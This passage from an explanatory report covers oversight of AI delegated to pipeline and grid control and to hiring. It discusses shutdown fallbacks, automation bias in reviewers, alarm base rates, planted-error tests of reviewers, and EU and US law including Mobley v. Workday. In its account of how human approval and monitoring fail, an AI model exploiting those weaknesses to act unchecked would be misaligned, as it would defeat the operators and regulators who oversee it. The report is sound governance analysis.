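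An emergency shutdown can itself cause an outage. Stopping a pipeline may leave a refinery without oil, and closing the pipeline's valves too quickly can cause a pressure surge. Power plants that disconnected to protect their equipment contributed to the blackout in Spain. When the AI is switched off, the backup controller should therefore normally keep the process running. If there is no immediate danger, the operator could first reduce the AI's authority, for example by requiring approval for each action.

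Operators may turn off a safeguard that steps in too often. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. Being able to turn the system off also increased pilots' trust in it.

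A pipeline company should let any controller on duty switch off the AI at once. It should require two people to bypass the automatic shutdown devices that protect against the AI, and any bypass should end on its own after a few hours.

These limits reduce throughput, and the company has to pay for the checker, the backup and the tests. It should subtract these costs from the expected benefit before deciding whether to use the AI. If the AI would be profitable only without the safeguards, the company should keep its present arrangement.

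The fallback also needs upkeep, or it will not work when needed. When engineers add a pump, they have to update the backup controller as well as the AI. The fallback should not depend on the AI's server or data feed, since a single fault could then disable both. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in 2003 after it took over the same stalled alarm program.

The surest way to test the fallback is to use it regularly, which also gives staff some practice. If the AI saves $1,000 a day, running the line without it on one randomly chosen day each month costs about $12,000 a year. The company finds out whether the fallback still works, and it can compare those days with the rest to check whether the AI does save $1,000 a day.

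## Keeping people able to catch errors and take over

Organisations that use AI in important decisions usually promise that a person will approve those decisions. In the US national laboratory report *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) call human oversight crucial for using generative AI in grid control rooms. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). But approval only protects people if the reviewer notices a wrong decision in time and can stop it.

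### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, explains why it is hard to keep operators able to catch errors and take over. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the rare, difficult cases and loses the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

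An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process oscillate around the target. A once-skilled operator who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. They will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that those running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has no such preparation, even if they have been in the control room all day.

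Watching for faults is no easier. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect faults, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail, which nobody did in Ohio in 2003. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

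A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipeline develops a small leak and the AI speeds up a pump to maintain pressure, the pressure reading stays normal. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes, such as the faster pump, and fail in an obvious way. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

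Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how fast skills fade. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports related evidence from students. Those who practised with generative AI did better during practice but 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. The 17% does not carry over to control rooms, because the students were learning a skill and a dispatcher would be trying to keep one. But good practice results hid the students' weakness until the AI was gone, and a control room's good record could hide the same weakness in its dispatchers.

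### What happens when people review biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, looked for something similar in hiring, using 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each task, participants saw a job description and five men's CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. A separate panel had rated these four about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified, partly to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

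Everyone first did the task without AI, as a control. They then did it with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AI advice, in random order. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers simulated the AI, but based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. They reversed its direction for some participants.

Participants had to pick three people, so any choice among the four qualified candidates favoured one group by two to one. The table shows how often White candidates were the favoured group for the better-paid jobs.

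| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

For the low-paid jobs, participants followed the severely biased advice about 85% of the time.

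The 90% is a share of decisions, and the effect on each candidate's chances was smaller. Without advice, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview, since participants chose three of the four. With advice severely biased towards White candidates, the chance was about 95% for each White candidate and 55% for each of the others. That is still an impact ratio of 0.58, well below the 0.8 threshold used in the US test for adverse impact.

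The experiment shows that reviewers can pass on a bias that is invisible in any single CV, so an employer has to count outcomes as well as review cases. It doesn't show that people would reject an obviously better applicant on an AI's advice, because the four candidates were equally good.

Wilson and colleagues found only weak remedies. Participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes, chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Scepticism helped only sometimes. Participants who considered the advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

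Professionals with money at stake behaved differently. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. A third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

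Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Yet they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. Reviewers can evidently resist an AI's advice in general without filtering out its bias.

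Automation bias probably depends partly on the kind of reviewer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies in which experts did their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for control rooms, though Gaudeul and colleagues' results show that expertise alone is not enough.

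### Evidence from control rooms and language-model assistants

There is much less evidence about operators. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, designed a test of how grid operators use a neural network that advises them on preparing for the loss of a line or generator. The test measures how long operators take, how far the resulting grid is outside its limits, how much they trust the tool, and how much mental effort they spend, as estimated from heart rate. It was tried on only one pilot participant, so utilities could use the method, but the study doesn't estimate how often operators catch bad advice.

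In another control-room experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster. The correlation can't show whether trust made them faster or whether they saved time by checking the AI's advice less, and reacting faster helps only when that advice is right.

Checking can also do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. A utility should therefore compare how operators perform with and without the AI, including in cases where the AI is wrong.

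Most recent work on language-model assistants concerns office tasks and study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and its suggestions shifted both the opinions in their text and their own opinions. The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Neither experiment involved a dispatcher, but the effort finding is relevant to control rooms. If accepting a switching plan takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the software encourages the operator to accept.

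### Why operators learn to ignore alarms

Operators may ignore a good alarm for a sensible reason. Suppose a pipeline's leak detector checks the line regularly, and one check in 10,000 takes place during a real leak. The detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. In a million checks, the detector would correctly report 99 leaks and raise 9,999 false alarms. A controller who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time, until the day it mattered.

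Catching more leaks hardly changes this. Even a detector that caught every leak would still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False alarms per 10,000 sound checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |

A second detector can have a similar effect. If it is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors, about half the alarms they agree on will be real, but only 98% of leaks will trigger both detectors. The company could shut down the line when both report a leak and have a controller investigate when only one does. This works only if the second detector uses different evidence, such as pressure along the line instead of the volumes entering and leaving it.

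CISA advises owners to find out how an AI's false alarms compare with the number of real events. An advertised "99% accuracy" doesn't give this comparison, so the buyer should ask the supplier how many alarms a controller will see in a year and how many are likely to be real.

### What a reviewer can do with 2,400 applications

Approval can also fail because reviewers don't have enough time. Reading 2,400 applications at three minutes each takes 120 hours, or three full working weeks. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified CV to imitate real screening, and even at that speed the 2,400 applications would take 40 hours.

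Reviewing only the rejections reduces the work but may still leave too much. If the software rejects 1,000 of the 2,400, reading those at three minutes each takes 50 hours. A recruiter who sets aside one four-hour afternoon has about 14 seconds for each. They may approve the whole list at once, so every rejection could formally count as reviewed by a person in the records even though nobody read any of them.

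An employer without 50 hours to spare should say so and review a random sample properly. Reading 100 rejections takes five hours and can show whether the software needs attention. But this doesn't help wrongly rejected applicants outside the sample unless the employer then reads more applications or lets people ask for a review. The record should show whether the reviewer opened each application and how long they spent on it.

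If an AI proposes a change to a dispatcher every five minutes and each takes two minutes to check, reviews take up 40% of the dispatcher's shift. Managers who want more proposals per hour need to add staff or accept that the AI is in effect making the decisions while a person watches.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that most people cannot do what these documents expect of them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often override risk-scoring programs, but mostly to detain people the programs would have released. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions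 to check the machine.

His more serious charge is that oversight can make a bad system acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has to sign off. That person then takes the blame for errors, even though managers chose the software.

Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard, and upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions people would have made without it, and that a score meant to improve decisions has to influence them, so its errors will influence them too.

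He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Automation bias is also weaker among experts doing familiar work, which suggests that the design of the job matters. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues would keep people in hiring decisions because people are flexible and can be held accountable. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses.

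Green wants algorithms to be supervised, and he and his critics disagree mainly about the burden of proof. They can show that human review sometimes works, but he wants evidence that it works in the case at hand before anyone relies on it. His standard seems right for delegation, and it is practical because an organisation can test its own reviewers. His doubts apply most strongly to mass hiring, where reviewers are rushed and rarely learn how their decisions turned out. A pipeline controller usually learns this sooner, and has pressure readings that may contradict the AI.

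### What to require

Reviewers need enough time to reach their own decision. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable only if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A company can use drills to measure how long its controllers take to understand a problem and decide what to do. If the slowest competent controller needs six minutes and a pipeline fault must be dealt with in four, human approval is not a safeguard for that decision.

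People supervising an AI also need information that has not passed through it. In a control room, that means separate instruments and a display that keeps working when the AI fails. In hiring, recruiters can record their own judgement before they see the AI's score. This is worth trying because Wilson and colleagues' participants treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, although the experiment did not test the practice directly.

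An AI's explanation is a poor substitute for independent information. CISA encourages operators to ask for explanations, but accepts that nobody yet knows whether the available techniques are adequate for operational technology. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

People overseeing an AI system need real authority to refuse its advice. A controller who stops a pump on reasonable evidence should face no penalty if the alarm turns out to be false, and rejecting advice should take no more effort than accepting it. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Written criteria for when to refuse would help with both problems. People could meet a quota of refusals by overriding good advice, so a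 quota would not help.

An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, blocking them from taking effect, and recording whether the reviewers catch them. For example, an employer could add 20 invented applicants with excellent qualifications to the software's rejections. If the recruiter reverses only two of these rejections, they are probably missing most of the software's real mistakes too.

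The results also show how much protection approval adds. If an AI gives dangerous advice once in 200 recommendations and controllers catch 60% of planted errors, about one recommendation in 500 would be dangerous and still be approved. A small test gives only a rough estimate, since a controller who catches 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%. Planted errors should resemble the AI's real past mistakes, because obvious ones would make controllers look better at catching errors than they are.

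Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. That is a good reason to run most of these tests on a simulator. If a company also plants errors during live work, it should tell staff in advance that it does so, reveal each test right after it ends and keep the tests out of the AI's performance record.

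Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift to keep their skills in use, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since no simulator can include a fault nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

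The company should track how much manual practice each person gets. Suppose a control room with 20 controllers runs without AI on one random day a month, and six of them work on any given day. Each would average between three and four manual days a year, but about one in eight would go six months without any. Half an hour of manual work in every shift would spread the practice more evenly. New recruits need more practice because they have no old skills to refresh. They should run the process by hand before they supervise an AI.

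### The pipeline control-room rule as a model

US law already requires some of this for the people who control oil and other hazardous-liquid pipelines. Besides the monthly and yearly checks described earlier, companies must record shift handovers and give controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. Enbridge did not record handovers before its 2010 spill. Training must cover abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise in which staff talk through an emergency.

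The rule is a good model because an inspector can check most of it from records. It requires the company to support alertness through staffing and schedules, whereas many oversight policies simply expect individuals to stay alert.

A company that adds AI would need to go further. The annual test of manual operation covers the communication plan, so a company could pass it without anybody running the line by hand. The rule also does not require planted errors. The yearly check that controllers have enough time for their alarms could become misleading. If an AI handles the routine alarms, controllers will have fewer alarms and appear to have plenty of time, but the remaining alarms will be the hard ones, and each may take much longer to work out. The company should therefore measure how long controllers spend on these alarms, as well as count all the alarms they receive.

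An employer could adapt the same approach by limiting how many applications a recruiter reviews in a day, recording who may overrule the software, and having each recruiter screen one vacancy a quarter without it. Screening without the software would keep recruiters in practice and give the employer human decisions to compare with the software's.

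## Settling who is responsible and what the law requires

When a delegated decision goes wrong, everyone involved can usually blame someone else. In hiring, for example, the recruiter can say they followed the software's recommendation, the employer that it relied on the vendor, and the vendor that it only supplied a score. An organisation should settle who is responsible for what before it delegates a decision to an AI system.

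### What each party can know and change

The developer trains the underlying model, and the vendor builds it into a product. The operator or employer decides what the product may do, and a controller or recruiter approves individual decisions. One company may have two of these roles. For example, pymetrics both trained and sold its hiring models.

| | Can know | Can change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
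| Developer | How it trained the model, and what its own tests found | The model | Faults it knew about or could have found |
| Vendor | How the product performs across all its clients | Instructions, default settings and updates | Its claims about the product, and warning clients of faults |
| Operator or employer | Local conditions, and how decisions turn out | The AI's authority, connections and cut-offs, and staffing | The decision to delegate, and its results |
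| Person who approves | The case in front of them, if they have time to read it | That one decision | Approving something they had the time and evidence to refuse |

The operator or employer bears the most responsibility because it alone decides what to connect the AI to, and the person who approves the AI's decisions bears the least. A recruiter who has 14 seconds to review each rejection cannot fairly be held responsible for mistakes on the list, so the manager who set that workload should be.

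No single party can see the whole problem. A hospital might find that its hiring software credits applicants with nursing licences they don't have. Only the vendor can check whether this happens at other hospitals, and perhaps only the developer can correct the model. The hospital, vendor and developer therefore need to share what they know, and a contract can require them to do so.

### What the contract should fix

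The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its default settings. Thirty days might be enough for a client to repeat its tests, and the vendor should keep the old version available until the client has finished. The vendor can install an urgent security fix at once if it reports the fix the same day. A vendor that rents its model from a developer can keep these commitments only if the developer makes matching ones to the vendor.

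The client should own the logs and be able to read them without the vendor's help, even after the contract ends. Each log entry should record the input, the output, the time and the model version. Lawsuits can concern events from several years earlier, so logs that the vendor deletes after 12 months may be gone when someone needs them.

The contract should also let the client test the product with invented applicants or simulated faults and show the results to a regulator. The client should be able to switch off any AI feature and keep the rest of the product. Otherwise a utility that distrusts one new feature might have to give up its whole maintenance system.

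An early version of a California bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), offers usable deadlines for reporting incidents. It would have required a report within four hours of detecting an urgent continuing threat, 24 hours for a death or serious injury, 72 hours for a major disruption and 14 days for anything else. A contract could set the same deadlines for the vendor. It should also require the vendor to preserve the model version involved, help with the investigation and warn other clients.

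The contract needs a separate clause on who pays for losses, because vendors often cap what they will pay. If a utility pays $200,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, a blackout that costs $5 million leaves the utility with $4.8 million of the loss. An employer cannot use a contract to sign away its duties to applicants, because the contract only divides costs between the companies that signed it. A small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. If those terms rule out testing or access to logs, the employer should give the software less authority or buy something else.

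EU law will make part of this compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and a breach can lead to a fine. A utility that turns a general-purpose AI product into a high-risk grid controller can legally become its provider. The original company must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A utility should check for such a clause before it starts building.

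### EU rules for infrastructure

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisations that use them must keep logs and assign competent people to oversee the system. The infrastructure category in *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The category does not list oil, so an oil pipeline like the one Enbridge ran in Michigan would fall outside it.

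These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. A company could therefore install a controller in November 2027, keep installing copies of it for years, and have a reason not to improve the design. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer data would count as a significant change.

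The meaning of "safety component" matters even more than the date. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* put most advisory tools outside the category.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
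| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

Excluding the imbalance forecast is the hardest of these decisions to justify. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead dispatchers and traders and affect grid stability, but excludes the system anyway. That is reasonable if a dispatcher checks each forecast, but not if a dispatch program acts on it automatically.

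According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines cover only systems that directly protect the infrastructure, and only at companies that governments have designated as critical. They exclude tools that optimise performance or cost. An AI that protects a line from overload would then be high-risk, but one that minimises the grid's running costs might not be, even though it could cause an overload. The July amendment may close this gap because it counts an optimisation tool as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's consultation on the draft ended in June, so the final guidelines may treat some of the examples differently.

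### US rules for infrastructure

NERC's mandatory grid standards apply to trained models indirectly. They require grid companies to keep the system within its operating limits, staff real-time control positions with certified operators, and authorise and record software changes on important control systems. A company that breaks a limit is responsible whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the action. But the standards suit software that behaves the same way until someone installs a new version, and they do not require testing how a trained model performs in conditions missing from its training data. They also apply to the high-voltage system, so an AI that switches local distribution lines would mostly be a matter for state regulators.

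Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 addresses AI directly but requires little. If an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, the company deploying it must write a reasonable risk-management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. The company may write the policy after the AI is running, and could comply without testing its fallback for when the AI fails. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

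California has considered two bills with stricter rules and passed neither. SB 833 would have required a person to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before they took effect. It applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered the privately owned utilities that supply most of the state's electricity. An agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead if requiring approval would substantially disrupt its operation. That exception would have covered the fastest systems, which are the hardest for people to supervise. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters.

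The same senator tried to cover utilities with a second bill, SB 1011 (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). *SB 1011* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, describes a requirement that qualified staff be able to override automated decisions, with human approval in some circumstances. The senator had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

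The two remaining requirements are New York's order on utilities' AI systems and the federal rule for pipeline control rooms. New York's order requires utilities to disclose a list of their AI systems but doesn't limit what the AI may do. Regulators wrote the pipeline rule for human controllers.

### Discrimination law and hiring software

The AI Act's hiring category is much broader than its infrastructure category. It covers AI meant for recruitment or selection, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, whether or not a malfunction would endanger anyone. The duties for hiring systems also start in December 2027. The July amendment does not oblige employers to look for bias, but it already lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so, under strict conditions and only where other data would not be enough.

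US federal law treats hiring software like any other method of selecting applicants. It prohibits employers from deliberately treating applicants differently because of race, sex, disability or an age of 40 or over. It also restricts practices that disproportionately shut out one group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify them. The adverse-impact test helps identify such practices. An employer can be liable for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

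Federal agencies have become less willing to bring cases about unintentional discrimination since April 2025, when a presidential order told them to give such cases low priority. The order did not repeal the law, and job applicants can still sue, but they have less access to evidence than federal investigators do.

The iTutorGroup settlement shows how much easier a case is when the software applies an explicit rule. The EEOC, the federal agency behind the adverse-impact test, alleged that the company, which hired online English tutors, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One applicant discovered this after reapplying with a more recent birth date but otherwise identical details and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

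That comes to at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant, which would hardly deter a large employer. The case is also weak evidence about how courts will treat trained models. An investigator who finds an age limit in the code can show discrimination without statistics. But a trained model may mark down older applicants without containing an explicit age limit, and different results for one pair of applications could be due to chance, so an investigator may need statistics to show that the model discriminates.

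### City and state hiring rules

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to reveal bias before anyone sues. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have them independently audited each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must calculate impact ratios for sex and race, but the law sets no ratio that employers must reach. The audit need not cover age or disability, and it may combine data from several employers, which can hide a disparity in a single job. The law applies only if the tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, so an employer can avoid it by concluding that its recruiters still make the decisions.

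Enforcement has been weak. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or nearly $550,000 over a year. But the city relied mainly on complaints, and the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had received only two in about two years. Few applicants will complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software scored them. The city also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

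State rules mostly attach new duties to existing discrimination law:

| State | Main rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI in a way that discriminates, even unintentionally, and must tell applicants they use it | It requires no audit |
| California | Since October 2025, regulations apply discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the records for four years | Testing for bias helps an employer's defence but is not compulsory |
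| Colorado | A 2024 law would require developers and employers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI | Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes, so employers should check the current text |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers cannot use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim | The applicant still has to prove the discrimination |

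Mills calls Connecticut's provision the strictest state rule on employer liability. It may change little in practice, because blaming the software was already a poor defence under federal law. California's record-keeping rule could matter more, because without records an applicant may have no evidence to prove a case.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important pending case concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

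Workday was not the employer, so Mobley had to argue that discrimination law covered it in some other way. The federal court in northern California rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The EEOC supported the agent theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid a loophole that would let employers hand their decisions to a company that discrimination law did not cover.

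In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard of proof at that stage as low. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reported that Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the relevant period.

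The 2026 rulings in Mobley v. Workday have mostly allowed the case to continue. The lawyer Heather Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March attracted wide comment but changed little. In June Workday failed to get claims under California law removed from the case. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants, not only employees, can sue over unintentional age discrimination. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

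In the latest step, on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger classes of applicants. It also asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the age collective, its members would have to sue individually.

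Workday argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weak because most applications end that way with or without AI. The comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants. Workday's point about differences between customers is stronger. The pymetrics records showed that disparities can appear in one job and not in another, which makes a single nationwide comparison unreliable. That finding also makes the applicants' position harder, because each of them lacks evidence about individual jobs. Their expert did not analyse age because the data Workday's side produced did not include it.

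The agent theory seems right for software that rejects people by default. A vendor has a stronger claim to be only a supplier if its software just shows a score beside an application that a recruiter reads anyway. The court may therefore need evidence of how recruiters used the scores, which employers can supply only if they kept logs.

### Where each body of law falls short

Hiring law works mainly after the harm, by giving an injured person the right to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit should make employers careful, but this works only if the person can discover the injury. The iTutorGroup applicant could change one birth date and see the result, but someone rejected by a trained model can rarely check so easily.

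Infrastructure regulation mainly sets requirements that apply before anything goes wrong, such as requiring utilities to train their operators and control software changes. This makes sense when one failure can black out a region. However, regulators designed these requirements around human operators and fixed rules, so an inspector can check a relay's setting but has no equivalent check for a trained model.

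Hiring regulators could require employers to keep a hiring tool's scores and count outcomes for each job, as grid companies keep operating records. Infrastructure regulators could require companies to test a model's results after every retraining, much as auditors test hiring tools by their outcomes instead of reading their code.

### Whether the duties should be stricter

The main argument for stricter duties is that much of the harm falls on people outside the company using the AI. An employer can save recruiters' time with a system that wrongly rejects applicants, and a utility can save fuel with one that causes blackouts for its customers. Lawsuits correct this poorly in hiring because few applicants can detect an error, and in infrastructure because compensation arrives after the damage. Experience with Local Law 144 also suggests that companies will not reliably disclose problems just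 because a rule requires it.

Critics of stricter rules can argue that delaying automation also harms people. A reactor that connected itself automatically might have reduced the Iberian blackout, but a law requiring a person to approve every action would have prohibited that automatic connection. Some hiring software may treat applicants more fairly than the recruiters it replaces. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and requiring new approval for every update discourages vendors from fixing faults. The EU made a similar argument for postponing its own rules, saying that duties that begin before the standards exist raise costs without making clear what companies must do.

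The critics make a stronger case against prior approval than against record-keeping. Keeping logs, counting outcomes and reporting incidents delays a useful tool very little, and without them nobody can tell whether the tool is useful. Prior approval makes more sense where an AI can act alone on equipment and a mistake would be hard to reverse. A demand forecast that a dispatcher reads does not need the same procedure as an agent that opens breakers. Laws that depend on whether a product counts as "AI" or as a "safety component" can regulate the forecast more strictly than the agent. A rule based on what the system is authorized to do would be harder to avoid by changing the label.

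Penalties also have to be large enough to deter companies from hiding incidents. The early version of SB 833 would have fined a company at most $500 for every seven days it failed to report an incident, or about $26,000 for a full year. A utility facing a lawsuit over a blackout might well prefer paying the fine to reporting the incident.
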